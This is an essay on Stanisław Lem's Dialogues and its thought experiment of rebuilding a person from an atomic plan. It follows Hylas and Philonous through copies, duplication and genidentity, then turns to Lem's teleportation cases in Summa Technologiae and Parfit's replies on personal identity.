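# Stanisław Lem's Dialogues: copies, resurrection and personal identity

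## The book and the cybernetics behind it

*Dialogues* (*Dialogi*, 1957) is a work of philosophy by Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), the Polish writer best known for his science fiction. It opens with the question of whether you would wake up if a machine rebuilt you atom for atom after your death. The person who woke would have your face and memories and would answer to your name, but he might still be a stranger who resembled you perfectly. Lem looked for an answer without appealing to a soul, and with the help of cybernetics, a science then less than ten years old.

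The book consists of eight conversations between two friends, Hylas and Philonous. In his preface to the second edition, which also opens the Slovak translation, *Dialógy* (2019), Lem dated the writing to 1954–56. But the Warsaw philosopher Okołowski (2006), in *Paradoks wskrzeszenia z atomów*, cites a 1994 remark in which Lem recalled writing the book in 1953 and sketching the first dialogue before 1950. That dialogue was published first, on its own, in the weekly *Nowa Kultura* on 20 January 1957, under a title that means "Dialogue on Resurrection from Atoms". For the book, Lem lengthened one of Hylas's speeches and cut Philonous's last one, which changed its sense slightly. The magazine version had ended with an explicit admission that the main problem, whether an individual human existence can be repeated, remained unsolved.

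For the second edition, published in 1972, Lem left the eight dialogues unchanged and added four essays. In the first, he compared his forecasts with how cybernetics had actually developed. The book did not appear in English until MIT Press published Peter Butko's translation on 28 September 2021, the date given in Barnes & Noble's listing.

### Berkeley's speakers, both now materialists

Lem took his two speakers, and some of his scenery, from George Berkeley, the Irish philosopher who denied that matter exists. On the title page of *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), Berkeley said he would demonstrate "the Incorporeal Nature of the Soul" and the providence of God, against sceptics and atheists. Hylas, whose name comes from the Greek word for matter, believes in material things, and Philonous, whose name means lover of mind, argues him out of this belief. When Hylas asks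 whether he seriously thinks that real existence consists in being perceived, Philonous tells him to ask the gardener why he thinks the cherry tree exists. The gardener will answer that he sees and feels it.

Berkeley's dialogues open early in the morning in a garden, where Hylas is walking because last night's conversation kept him from sleep. Lem's Hylas is in a park, preoccupied with an idea he worked on the night before, that people will one day achieve immortality. In the English version on Lem.pl, the official site, Philonous immediately asks whether Hylas has given up his materialism. Hylas firmly denies it, saying that the idea follows from materialism.

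Philonous does not dispute the materialism, and here Lem leaves his model. As Okołowski reads the book, the two men share one view of the world and Philonous is simply the more prudent of them. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, a study of Lem's essays, likewise has Hylas as the naive enthusiast and Philonous as the thoughtful sage. So Lem's Philonous accepts his friend's premises and asks, case after case, what follows from them. This makes the problem harder than it would have been for Berkeley. Anyone who believes in an incorporeal soul can let the soul settle who wakes up. Lem's pair have denied themselves that way out, and must find whatever makes a man the same man among atoms and their arrangements. (Lem later called the borrowed names a joke, which he thought worked best in the first dialogue, with its archaic manner.)

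### Feedback, information and pattern

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field with a 1948 book and coined its name from the Greek for "helmsman". He followed it in 1950 with a popular account, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The field grew out of wartime work on fast calculation for gunnery. Majewski recounts that mathematicians, engineers, biologists and doctors who met at Harvard in the early 1940s noticed that the same formulas described certain processes in calculating machines and in the human nervous system.

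The most important of these processes is feedback, in which a system's output returns to its input and affects what it does next. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and turns the heater off when the room is warm, whereas a timer turns it off after an hour regardless of the temperature. Wiener, in the quotations at Organism.earth, similarly defines feedback as controlling a machine by its actual performance rather than its expected performance. Reaching for a cup also depends on feedback, since the eyes and muscles keep signalling how far the hand still has to go. If feedback arrives late, the system overcorrects and swings back and forth. Majewski gives the disturbed movement of Parkinson's disease as an example of this problem in the body.

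Information is the other basic notion. Physicists measure the disorder of a system by its entropy, which is high when very many arrangements of the parts would do equally well (a shuffled pack of cards) and low when only a few would (a pack in order of suit and number). Lem derives information from thermodynamics by defining it as the reverse of entropy, a definition that reappears in *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanislawa Lema* (2025), a Polish presentation on his cybernetics. Anything with an improbable order carries information, and a living body has a great deal of such order. Feedback helps to maintain it, holding off the general drift towards disorder for a while and in one place.

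This leads easily to the view that an organism is a pattern that persists while its matter is replaced. Wiener compared people to "whirlpools in a river of ever-flowing water". Hylas makes the same point about himself at the start of Lem's first dialogue. Food, drink and air keep replacing his atoms, and by his reckoning every particle of his old body is drifting in rivers and clouds after a few weeks. Yet he still feels himself to be the Hylas who played in the same park as a small boy, so he concludes that only his structure can have lasted.

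Wiener thought that if the pattern is what counts, it could in principle be transmitted. In a passage of *The Human Use of Human Beings* that Majewski quotes, he wrote that only "technical difficulties" seem to prevent us from sending a man's pattern by telegraph, the worst being to keep the organism alive during so radical a reconstruction. He called the idea itself "highly plausible" and pointed to the butterfly, which is rebuilt about as drastically inside the pupa. Majewski suggests that this chapter may have prompted Lem's first two dialogues. Okołowski is firmer, naming Wiener as the inspiration and referring to Lem's later books, which present the remark as half-joking.

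Wiener may have been joking, but his worry was an engineer's worry about whether it could be done. Lem assumes that it can. He imagines a machine that never makes a mistake and asks whether the man who steps out is the man who went in, a question that no technical success would settle.

He also gives the word "pattern" a stricter meaning than Wiener did. Wiener wrote, in lines that Brain Pickings (2018) reprints, that we describe an organism by answering certain questions that bring out its pattern, without trying to specify each molecule. Hylas wants an *atomic copy*, a body with the same kinds of atoms in the same arrangement as the original. This stricter meaning helps the argument, because nobody can then blame the failure of a copy on a missing detail. Wiener's looser meaning, in which the organisation matters but the material does not, becomes important later in the book, when Lem considers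 moving a mind into an electrical network.

### Two senses of "the same"

Much of what follows depends on an ambiguity in the word "same". Two prints of one photograph are the same in the sense that they are exactly alike, which philosophers call *qualitative identity*. But they are still two things, and if you burn one, the other remains. *Numerical identity* is being one and the same thing, even if its appearance changes. A print that fades in the sun until it hardly resembles its former state is still numerically the same print.

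Polish has a pair of everyday expressions for this distinction, which amount to "such a one" and "the very one". Owczarek (2018), in *Rozważania o filozofii umysłu na podstawie Dialogów Stanisława Lema*, an article on the philosophy of mind in the book, finds the distinction in the first dialogue. Hylas draws it himself in his opening speech, when he says that the new atoms in his body are not the very ones that were there a month ago, only such ones, of the same kind, and that this is quite enough. It may be enough for atoms, but a man who hopes to survive his own death needs numerical identity. The later person must be a *continuation* of him, someone in whom he is still alive, and not just a perfect likeness.

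### The eight dialogues and their readers

Lem raises this question in Dialogue I, with a condemned man and a copying machine, and in II he extends it to physics and the relation of consciousness to matter. In III he turns to the growth of an embryo, which he treats as the processing of information. He argues that the increase in order as the embryo develops only appears to break the law that disorder grows. In IV the friends discuss existing theories of mind and the difficulty of giving a machine senses and movement, and in V they try to describe consciousness, and even free will, as features of a network with feedback. In VI Lem returns to the hope of immortality, this time through the transfer of a person's mind into an artificial network. According to Majewski, Lem thought this was the only form of immortality open to human beings.

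The last two dialogues concern society. In VII, the longest, Lem applies the idea of feedback to capitalism and socialism. He argues that under central planning, decisions drift upwards to a small group that soon has more to regulate than it can take in. News of a change in demand must travel up to this group and orders must travel back down, so the response comes late. VIII deals with the individual's place in such systems and ends with confidence that people will build a better world.

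Hardly anyone noticed the book in 1957. Majewski found three responses in the Polish press: a note in *Nowa Kultura*, a summary in *Nowe Książki*, and a review in the party daily *Trybuna Ludu* by Wacław Sadkowski, who thought Philonous's long speeches boring and pointless. Among Polish cyberneticists, only Henryk Greniewski mentioned it. Politics was part of the reason. As late as 1955, a philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw had an entry condemning cybernetics as "a reactionary pseudoscience", and Wiener's popular book did not come out in Polish until 1960. Lem had slowly worked through Wiener's *Cybernetics* in English with a dictionary. Most of his readers had never read any of it, and he explained very little to them. Decades later, on Lem.pl, he judged that he had written *Dialogues* too early, so that its problems had seemed too abstract.

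When critics returned to *Dialogues*, they tended to read it politically. They took the cybernetic vocabulary as a disguise and the first six dialogues as a long, misleading approach to the attack on central planning in Dialogue VII. Owczarek attributes a version of this view to the Lem scholar Jerzy Jarzębski and disputes it. She thinks Lem's main aim in the book is to ask whether, and on what conditions, a human consciousness could be transplanted into an electronic brain. Majewski allows the political reading but finds it narrow. He objects that it reduces the book to a pamphlet, and he finds it hard to believe that Lem wrote all of it merely to hide one attack.

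The history of the text favours the objectors. Lem first published the opening dialogue on its own, without any political chapters to disguise, and he returned to its paradox in book after book for some fifty years. Cybernetics would also have been an odd disguise in 1954, when the official view still condemned it. A few years earlier, at a meeting on his novel *The Magellan Nebula*, critics had accused Lem of smuggling in cybernetics under the invented name "mechaneuristics". This does not make the political chapters an afterthought. In 1971 Lem thought the second part of the book had aged less than the first.

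Lem was critical of the rest. In that year's preface he called *Dialogues* a book "conceived under the spell of cybernetics" and a testimony to an "almost limitless cognitive optimism", in Penguin Random House's English wording. He wrote that some of its facts were out of date and that its predictions had proved false or needed correction. After almost every upheaval in science, he thought, people expect progress to run straight from then on, without the turns and dead ends that came before. Cybernetics had not ended specialisation in science, as its enthusiasts had hoped, and computers had not become the equal partners of human beings. But because computers had become indispensable to running the world economy, which nobody had expected, Lem distrusted the pessimism that follows such disappointments as much as the earlier enthusiasm. He left the text of the dialogues unchanged. In his later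 recollections on Lem.pl, forty-six years after writing about the machine that rebuilds the dead, he held that the paradox was still valid.

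## The condemned man and the copying machine

In Hiroo Yamagata's Japanese translation, Lem's *対話* (2026), the paradox takes up fourteen pages and starts from chemistry. Hylas observes that a stone, a leaf and human blood contain the same kinds of atoms, so they can differ only in how those atoms are arranged. His own atoms come and go, so their arrangement must have kept him the same Hylas since he was a boy. Chemists can already make artificial diamonds and synthesize urea and proteins in a test tube. He expects that one day, perhaps in a million years, they will assemble a whole living body. Anyone who gives the machine a dead man's structural plan will then see him step out healthy and smiling. Hylas adds that no soul could have left in the meantime, because there are no souls.

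Okołowski reduces this to three premises:

1. Only atoms and arrangements of atoms exist.
2. Who somebody is depends only on his atomic structure. X is the same person as Y exactly when X's structure is identical with Y's, and any atom may give way to another of its kind.
3. It is possible in principle to copy a person's structure, by putting suitable atoms into the same arrangement.

The conclusion is that a dead man can be brought back to life. He was nothing but an arrangement of atoms (premise 1), a machine can produce that arrangement again (premise 3), and whoever has it is the man who died (premise 2). Philonous immediately agrees with the second premise and only wants to ask a few questions about the machine.

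### A copy made too early

Suppose, he says, that a tyrant is going to execute Hylas at seven this morning. It is now six, and Hylas, frightened and miserable, has gone out for a last walk and met a friend who has just finished building the machine. Hylas is delighted when the friend promises to start it right after the execution. The copy will have Hylas's memories and wishes as well as his body, because memory lies in the structure of the brain.

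Because machines sometimes fail, Philonous then offers to make the rescue even safer by building the second Hylas right away and letting him wait for the execution. Afterwards, Philonous and Hylas can enjoy the new life together.

Hylas calls this nonsense and says that man would be a double, a kind of twin. In the Slovak version, which is fuller at this point, he explains that the copy would be a "he" to him, like any other man, because Hylas would see him standing outside himself. His friends and relatives would have a perfect illusion that Hylas lived on, but he would be dead. If Hylas handed the copy a wet, withered leaf, the copy would be the one to smell it.

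The leaf introduces something that atoms and structures had seemed to cover. Paweł Grabarczyk describes it in terms of a first-person perspective, according to the summary of his commentary in *What Did Lem Think Over?* (Dzida, Jędrejek and Łukasik, 2022). We can only observe a lifeless thing from outside, but a copied human being also has experiences, and they are not those of the man whose body was copied.

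Hylas asks Philonous to make the copy after his death. Philonous asks what difference that makes. Hylas says that a copy made earlier would see him and know about the execution. Philonous replies that he could keep the copy drugged and asleep until it is over. Hylas admits that this was not the point and makes the stronger argument that nobody can be the continuation of a man who is still alive somewhere else. It follows that the man in the machine is a stranger if the machine finishes a millionth of a second before Hylas dies, but is Hylas if it finishes a millionth of a second after. Hylas draws this conclusion himself and finds it strange, but he accepts it. Majewski points out that nobody can even say precisely when death occurs.

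Okołowski takes this to be the first contradiction. A copy is Hylas if it is made after his death but not if it is made before, although the death changes nothing in the copy. Hylas cannot keep the second premise in its original form, because the structure is the same in both cases and the answer is different. He has in effect added the condition that the original must no longer be alive. Philonous spends the next part of the conversation on this condition.

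### The antidote

The tyrant will use a poison that takes an hour to work, and Philonous will start the machine the moment Hylas ceases to exist. But just then the tyrant orders his physician to pour an antidote down Hylas's throat. Hylas protests that nobody can revive the dead. Philonous answers that surgeons already revive patients who are clinically dead, and that this is much easier than building a man from atoms. Hylas is certain that he himself would wake up in the poisoned body. The copy, who was Hylas a moment ago, must therefore have stopped being Hylas.

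Philonous asks Hylas to imagine being the copy. He has just stepped out of the machine and feels himself to be Hylas in every limb. Far away, a doctor gives an antidote to somebody else. Would he notice any change in himself? Hylas admits that he would not. In a line Owczarek quotes, Philonous concludes that no causal bond connects Hylas, or anything that happens to him, to the person the machine has made.

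This is too strong as stated. The machine works from Hylas's atomic plan, so his life up to the recording does shape the copy. Nothing that happens to him afterwards can affect it, including his death. It is hard to see how his death could have made the copy Hylas if reviving him could not make it someone else.

Hylas suggests waiting until the old body has completely disappeared. Philonous replies that the resurrection would then depend on how fast a corpse rots, and that a tyrant could keep his victims dead forever by embalming them.

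### Agreement, words and descent

Hylas now proposes to set living things aside and consider an ivory cameo. (This is the speech Lem lengthened for the book.) Suppose somebody takes the cameo apart into atoms and puts the same atoms back exactly as they were. No examination will reveal a difference between the earlier cameo and the later one. Whether they are the same cameo is therefore a matter of convention, and if we agree to call the later one a continuation of the earlier one, it is.

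Philonous accepts this for the cameo. Applied to the man who is going to die at seven, however, it means that a prior agreement decides whether he will ever wake up, and the same would hold for a patient whom a surgeon revives on the operating table. Hylas sees that this is absurd but not why, since a man is as material as a stone or a ball of wool. Philonous explains that we choose the test by which we judge an object to be the same. Other people can choose such a test for Hylas too, but nobody chooses a method for finding out whether he himself is conscious, so Hylas has nothing to agree about.

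The question may be empty. Hylas points out that no experiment could settle it, because the copy will always claim to be Hylas and will remember this very conversation. Okołowski thinks this concedes slightly too much, since a witness who saw one man die and the other being made could tell them apart, even though their structures are indistinguishable. Still, their different histories do not explain why the copy should not be a continuation.

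Philonous grants that no experiment will help, so he relies on logic. He argues that the copy either is a continuation of Hylas or is not, and that if one answer leads to a contradiction, the other must be true. He adds that a pseudo-problem does not exist, so if the question is a pseudo-problem, Hylas has no reason to worry about seven o'clock. Hylas has a fair reply, which is that he is worried because the execution is real, and his fear of it proves nothing about resurrection.

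Hylas next supposes that the machine makes a copy, called Ex-Prime, of a living man called Ex. Both remember the same past, but only Ex lived through it. Hylas infers that a person's identity requires the right structure, and that this structure must also have come from the ones before it. He borrows the term *genidentity* from the German psychologist Kurt Lewin for this causal descent of a thing's present state from its earlier states.

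Philonous replies with the example of a corpse. If the tyrant's men smother Hylas, a scientist can truthfully certify that the body is genidentical with him, but Hylas will still be dead. This shows that descent is not enough to keep a man alive. But Hylas had only said that descent was necessary, so the example does not count against his claim.

Philonous's questions about spare parts make a better argument. If thugs cut off Hylas's arm and the machine makes him a new one, he is still Hylas. If they cut off his head and the machine builds a new body for it, Hylas thinks he would come back to life. Neither the new arm nor the new body descends from the old one, so why should the answer change when the machine makes the head as well? Hylas could have said that the descent of the brain is what matters, but he changes the subject.

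Okołowski also rejects the appeal to genidentity, and his reason is more damaging. A causal chain joins Hylas to his corpse, and another joins him to the sperm cell from which he grew, but neither of those is Hylas. We would have to restrict the chain to the stretch along which he remains the same person, and to do that we must already know what makes him the same person. (Lem nevertheless returned to the idea in later years.)

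### Sleep and false news

Philonous had discussed the methods we use to judge whether an object is still the same, and Hylas now suggests that these should involve continuous observation. But everyone loses the sense of existing while asleep each night and wakes as the same person.

Hylas then suggests that the trouble may come from making the condemned man think about his death. Suppose the man goes to bed suspecting nothing. During the night somebody destroys him and puts a sleeping copy in his place. When the copy wakes up in the morning, Hylas thinks, he is surely the man who went to sleep.

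Philonous says he has not heard Hylas make so many errors in a long time. He notes in passing that killing a man without his knowledge is no smaller a crime, but he is more interested in why the copy has to be asleep and in the same bed. Place and sleep could matter only if a single, indivisible "I" had to cross from the dead body to the new one and needed a short, quiet passage. Hylas has therefore brought back the soul that he began by denying. Philonous adds that a rule about resurrection must hold wherever people perform one, just as a theory of gravitation must cover pears and the moon as well as apples.

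He therefore moves the death as far away as he can. In the future, people who go on dangerous voyages between the stars will leave their atomic plans at home. A family hears that their traveller has died in the fires of Sirius and starts the machine, and a man jumps out, alive and smiling. Hylas cannot see why distance should make a difference, so he has to accept the man as the traveller's continuation. But the news turns out to be false, and the traveller comes home. Hylas then says that the family made a mistake and the man from the machine is only an imitation.

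Philonous asks how a message from space could be connected to the thoughts and character of a man whom a machine is assembling from atoms. Hylas admits that there is no connection. His proviso, that the original must be dead, now looks even harder to defend than it did in the execution chamber. The man in the family's house may be someone who survived a fire or someone a week old, depending entirely on the condition of another body light years away. Neither he nor anyone who examines him can tell which he is.

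Hylas blames the problem on grammar, arguing that once a man has ceased to exist, it makes no sense to ask what is possible "for him". Philonous replies that he is talking to a living man. In a quarter of an hour, either Hylas will open his eyes, see the sky and hear the birds, or he will never exist again and a very similar person will replace him for everybody else. Hylas cannot name a third possibility. The British philosopher Derek Parfit would not have accepted this choice. According to Dzida and colleagues, he held that nobody can say unequivocally whether a person survives such copying.

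They also discuss whether yesterday's Hylas still exists today. His body exists in the same sense as the robe he wore, but yesterday's impressions survive only as traces in the brain, which Philonous compares to creases left in the cloth by sitting on a porch. He admits that this doesn't help solve the main problem. But it shows that a copy's memories prove little, since a machine that reproduced the robe would also reproduce the creases, in cloth that had never been near the porch.

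### A universe of Hylases

Hylas now thinks that they have been confusing the objective and the subjective. Philonous cheerfully offers to be objective and ask no more questions about the fear of death. Instead, he will kill Hylas and then make enough copies of him to inhabit every planet and star, because he loves his friend so much.

With the original dead, every copy meets the proviso. Yet Hylas agrees that each would have his own private "I". They cannot all be Hylas, because if copy A is Hylas and copy B is Hylas, then A is B, although A may be asleep on one planet while B is having lunch on another. Nothing singles out one copy as the real one, either. When asked which of them is his continuation, Hylas answers that by logic none of them is.

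This is the problem of *duplication*, in which two or more candidates have an equal claim to be the continuation of one person. It is an objection to the second premise even when no original is left alive. If we added another proviso, that there must be only one copy, then whether the first copy was Hylas would depend on whether a second had been made in secret on a distant planet. Philonous has already dealt with that sort of dependence in the story of the traveller.

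Hylas tries to argue that all the copies are him. If someone draws several equilateral triangles, there is structurally only one triangle, repeated many times. The army might likewise be one person, Hylas, repeated many times. Philonous finds this very clear and reasonable. In that case, he says, Hylas will surely let him make the copy now, while Hylas is still alive, because when the tyrant has killed one Hylas, the same person will go on living in the other.

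Hylas still does not want the copy. The triangle argument conflates being exactly alike (qualitative identity) with being one and the same thing (numerical identity). Philonous observes that a twin never mistakes himself for his brother, even though other people may confuse the two.

### Ice and old atoms

Nearly everything so far has counted against the machine, but with the tyrant about to arrive, Philonous offers a case in its favour. He explains that the poison and the smothering were only examples. The tyrant actually means to freeze Hylas until all movement in his body stops, even the vibration of the atoms, and to throw the block of ice into the Arctic Ocean. Hylas agrees that this would be death. Philonous, as a loyal friend, would then pull the block out, thaw it and start the molecules moving again. Hylas is certain that the revived man would be himself.

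So identity can survive a complete stop. Now suppose that the tyrant scatters the atoms of Hylas's body, and Philonous gathers them up and puts each one back. Hylas says that he would come back to life in this case too. He doesn't use the possible objection that the scattered body, unlike the frozen one, ceased to exist.

Philonous now makes two copies, one from Hylas's old atoms and the other from new atoms of the same kinds. Hylas at first picks the copy with the old atoms. But the argument assumes that atoms of the same kind are indistinguishable, which makes the two copies indistinguishable too. Grabarczyk notes that quantum mechanics supports this assumption. He adds that the old atoms would be a poor basis for identity even if we could follow them through space. Plants feed on the soil in which our ancestors lie, and we eat the plants, so the same atom may have belonged to several people.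 Hylas has to give up his preference and is left with two equal candidates again.

Okołowski finds an early form of this case in Lucretius, the Roman poet who set out the ancient theory of atoms. Lucretius accepted that our matter might one day come together again just as it is now. He thought this would mean nothing to us, because the break in life would have cut off our memory. Lem's machine copies the memories along with everything else, so Hylas cannot give this answer.

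### Philonous's verdict

It is nearly seven, and the tyrant is approaching. Philonous demands a final answer on how he should set the machine so that Hylas himself will open his eyes. Hylas has none, and complains that Philonous has proved that something besides atoms and their structure stands in the way of resurrection. He asks whether this is a proof of the immaterial soul, which he did not expect from Philonous.

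Philonous denies it. He has refuted one thesis that Hylas took for granted, that consciousness can be reduced to atoms or their structure, but consciousness may still be a material phenomenon. To understand it, people will have to combine sciences that now seem far apart, such as psychology with the theory of electrical circuits, and thermodynamics with logic.

Philonous has attacked the second of the three premises almost throughout, most directly with the advance copy and the crowd. The antidote and the traveller make it hard to repair that premise by adding a condition about the original, while the ice and the two sets of atoms make it hard to replace it with a rule about unbroken activity or the original matter. He does not address the third premise until Dialogue II, where he uses the uncertainty principle. His verdict appears to contradict the first premise, but Okołowski thinks Philonous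 means to rescue the premise by treating consciousness as an emergent property, which belongs to certain material systems as wholes and not to their parts.

Okołowski does not think the rescue works. If consciousness arises from a material system, he sees no reason why two identical systems should give rise to different consciousnesses. Nobody could verify such a difference, so it cannot serve as the solution. Besides, two people are distinct even while both are unconscious.

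The reasoning behind the verdict also has a gap. The crowd of Hylases shows that many different people can have the same structure, but not that the consciousness of any one of them consists of something more than atoms in a structure. Two identical cameos are also two separate objects, and nobody concludes from this that a cameo is more than its ivory and its shape.

Okołowski sees another weakness in the word "structure". If it means the position of every atom at one moment, the boy in the park and the grown Hylas have different structures, so the second premise implies that they are different people even without the machine. If it means a pattern that extends over a lifetime, the premise requires the boy and the man to be alike in some essential respect, which nobody in the dialogue specifies. Okołowski suspects that the concept of a person breaks down here, because it developed for creatures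 in whom one personality always goes with one organism, and the machine separates the two.

For these reasons he prefers the ending of the first printing, in *Nowa Kultura*, where Lem left the main question open, to that of the book version, which expresses confidence in future science. Lem later maintained on Lem.pl that he had demonstrated by logic that even a complete atomic blueprint would not bring anyone back. He added that he had not understood this result when he wrote the dialogue, but half a century later he attributed it to the quantum level, where the logic is different.

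## The man sent by telegraph: Lem's explanations and Parfit's answer

Seven years after *Dialogues*, Lem (1964) turned the copying machine into a means of transport in *Summa Technologiae*, a treatise on what technology might make possible. He started from Wiener's remark about telegraphing a man. A machine scans Mr Smith, a bank clerk, and records an "atomic description" of him. An operator sends the description by wire to a second machine, which builds a body from it, and a healthy Smith steps out. Because the operator wants to transport Smith, not duplicate him, somebody has to destroy the man who was scanned.

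The problem arises when the operator sends the same description twice, because two identical men step out. If he broadcasts it by radio to receivers on mountain tops, planets and moons, a single transmission produces a million of them. No questioning can tell them apart, so Lem thinks either all of them are Smith or none is. If a crocodile in the Nile eats one, Smith has died and yet is alive in many other places. The others do not feel the bite, since only their likeness connects them.

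So far the telegraph case repeats the problem of the crowd of Hylases, with a transmitter added. Lem then adds a comparison with brain surgery. Surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, in monkeys, and the animals then behaved as if they had two partly independent brains. Lem imagines the same operation on Smith, done slowly enough for each half to recover. He assumes that both halves hold all of Smith's memories and character, though he admits that this contradicts the anatomy. The result is two Smiths in one skull, and a second operation gives each half its own body. Lem calls it meaningless to ask which of them is the real Smith, since each has an equal right to consider himself the continuation.

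He compares the result to Einstein's relativity, where a measurement depends on the frame of reference. Every man who leaves a receiver is the continuation of Smith from his own point of view, but none of them is from the point of view of the Smith who entered the cabin.

### The hammer and the two scanners

Lem imagines a scan that leaves the traveller, Smith, unharmed. Copies of him walk out of the receivers while he stands in the cabin, unaware of them. For Smith to arrive anywhere, somebody must now kill him with a hammer, and at the moment of the blow he must turn into one of the distant men, or all of them. The signal did not carry him there, so it is absurd to expect a smashed skull to do it. Lem concludes that Smith will be dead for good. He makes the same point with a copied Rembrandt. Burning the original removes the only object that could cast doubt on the copy, but the copy still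 has a different history.

A defender of the telegraph might answer that a proper machine would destroy the traveller in the act of scanning, so that the awkward moment with the hammer never came. Lem therefore describes two scanners. Device O reads the position of every atom with electromagnetic fields, in about 10²⁰ readings, and disturbs the atoms so little that Smith can walk home. Device N fires particles at his atoms, layer by layer, works out where each one was from the way the particle bounces off, and scatters him into a cloud. Both produce the same record. The argument then runs:

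1. With device O, the man at the receiver is not Smith's continuation, because Smith is still in the cabin.
2. Everything that happens at the receiver is the same with device N.
3. So with device N, too, the man at the receiver is not Smith's continuation.

This argument is tidier than anything in Dialogue I, since the scanners differ only in how much they harm the person scanned. But to get from the second step to the third, Lem needs the further premise that whether a later man is Smith cannot depend on whether somebody else is alive. One can deny this and say that the copy is Smith as long as nobody has a better claim. Hylas tried that answer, and the case of the traveller who came home from Sirius showed the problem with it.

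Before he comes to the scanners, Lem describes a case that is harder for him. He imagines freezing Smith to absolute zero, removing the atoms of his brain one by one, storing them in test tubes and putting them all back. Smith thaws and goes home, and nobody doubts that it is him. Then a second Smith walks in. An assistant had knocked over the tubes, swept up half of the spilled atoms and replaced the rest from stock, and a colleague had done the same with the other half. Each Smith therefore has roughly half of the original atoms. Lem finds no test that could settle which of them, if either, is the original Smith, and he is not sure whether the laboratory has killed anyone. Appealing to a soul would not help him, because the surgeon would have cut it in two and any copying machine could make more.

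### The uncertainty principle

Lem uses the hammer and the scanners to argue that the copy is somebody else, but he still has to explain what the original has that the copy lacks. He offered several explanations over the years, the earliest in Dialogue II, where Philonous appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. In its usual form, the principle is that the spread in an atom's position multiplied by the spread in its momentum is never less than a fixed, tiny amount (Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2), which limits how definite the two can be together. Philonous says more simply that nobody can locate an atom exactly, and he compares its image to a photograph of something that moved during the exposure. The blur is in the atom, not the instrument. He concludes that an exact atomic plan is impossible, and that the contradictions in the friends' first conversation arose because they had told the machine to do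 something that makes no sense.

Hylas calls this a technical difficulty. Philonous answers with a story about a tribe on a plain whose sharpest observer notices that nobody can see beyond two thousand paces. The elders want to suppress this discouraging news, but the limit is the first sign that the earth is round. Philonous thinks a prohibition in physics is likewise knowledge about atoms.

Hylas then improves his reply by pointing out that chemists already synthesize simple protein molecules indistinguishable from natural ones, and that nature produces identical twins. He adds that a copy may not have to be exact, since a nearly perfect one that woke up with his memories would raise every question from the execution chamber again. Philonous backs down and says he was only offering one possibility.

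He was right to concede. A man's atoms shift and change places all day, by far more than the quantum uncertainty in their positions, and he remains the same man. His identity therefore cannot depend on their exact positions.

Philonous also suggests that death may permanently break the continuity of subjective time. A sleeper often wakes at the hour he chose, so some clock in the brain must keep running, and even a clinically dead patient has measurable currents in the cortex. But the Hylas whom Philonous pulled from the Arctic Ocean had no running clock, and both friends agreed that he came back.

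In Dialogue III Hylas tries again, now requiring both the same structure and the same atoms for personal identity. Philonous imagines him stranded on a desert island with his hungry copy. The copy eats him, and in time its muscles and brain consist of molecules that used to be part of Hylas. The copy now meets both conditions, even though Hylas is dead.

### Causal descent

In *Summa Technologiae* Lem returned to genidentity, the causal descent that Hylas had proposed in Dialogue I. Lem imagines cutting a fertilized egg in two and freezing one half. The other half grows into a man, who dies at twenty. Someone then thaws the frozen half, and twenty years later there is a second young man just like the first. Lem argues that anyone who calls an atomic copy a continuation must say the same of this late twin, and ultimately of every twin. (The comparison is imperfect, because the late twin has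 none of the dead man's memories.) But a boy of eight and the same person at eighty resemble each other less than twins do, so Lem concludes that descent counts, not the amount of shared information. English readers can easily miss this, because the translation has "genetically identical" where the Polish sentence that Okołowski quotes has the word for genidentity. Twins are genetically identical, so the English wording reverses Lem's conclusion.

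Philonous's example of the corpse counts against this version, which makes descent decisive. Okołowski adds that nobody has explained what kind of causal bond is needed. This omission matters more because Lem himself points out that Smith's body causes the atomic description and the description causes the copies, so the copies descend from Smith as well. To exclude them, Lem would have to explain why descent through a living body keeps a man alive and descent through a record does not. He does say that the record is more than an "insert" in one continuous life, but his only support for this is the argument from the two scanners.

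### Lem's late explanations

Nearly half a century after *Dialogues*, Lem went back to physics. Okołowski reports that Lem now located a person's individuality in the "quantum-statistical" foundations of matter and spoke of a general principle that nobody can recreate anything from atoms. In the *Summa*, he had still assumed that a record could match its original sign for sign.

Yet Lem also undermined this explanation. In a 1996 book of essays he accepted the view of physicists who think life goes on at the level of atoms and no deeper, and he wrote that the quantum level would not help explain consciousness. According to Owczarek, he was rejecting the theory of Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, who trace consciousness to quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. Majewski later credited Dialogue II with foreshadowing their theory, but Lem had seen it as one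 more attempt to find a particular place in the brain for something spread throughout it. If Lem was right, an ordinary copy made of atoms would be good enough, and the paradox would return.

Later physics does not help him either. A 1982 theorem shows that no one can duplicate an unknown quantum state, but physicists can move such a state elsewhere by quantum teleportation, which destroys it at the starting point. If Smith's identity lay in his exact quantum state, the million Smiths would be impossible, and the single telegraphed Smith might be the real one. Lem also remarks that our logic fails at the quantum level, but this does not affect the argument from duplication, because a man asleep and a man at lunch are two men under any logic that applies to people.

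Lem's second late explanation was irreversibility. Every life, he said, feeds on informational order and burns it, and no technology can get rid of the ash. Okołowski takes this to mean that living uses up a person's possibilities, some by realizing them and others by missing them, and that nobody can continue a life that has run its course. He also recognizes that this doesn't apply to Hylas, who is about to die in the middle of his life. Hylas's copy would only take up the possibilities that the tyrant cut short, so irreversibility gives no reason to deny that the copy is Hylas.

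### Parfit's answer

Derek Parfit used almost the same machine to ask a different question. Parfit (1995) retells the simple version in *The Unimportance of Identity*. He presses a button on Earth, and a machine destroys his body while recording the exact states of all his cells. The information goes by radio to Mars, where another machine makes a perfect copy out of organic materials. Some people regard this as merely the fastest way to travel, while others think he would be making a terrible mistake. In *Thought experiment 12*, Edmonds (2025) contrasts this machine, which plainly makes a copy, with the transporter in *Star Trek*, whose fans disagree about whether it takes Captain Kirk's molecules apart and reassembles them or makes a copy of him.

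In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit added the branch-line case. A new scanner leaves the traveller on Earth intact except for damage to his heart, which will kill him within a few days. He can talk to his replica on Mars, who will love his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit claims that having such a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, without claiming that the replica is the traveller.

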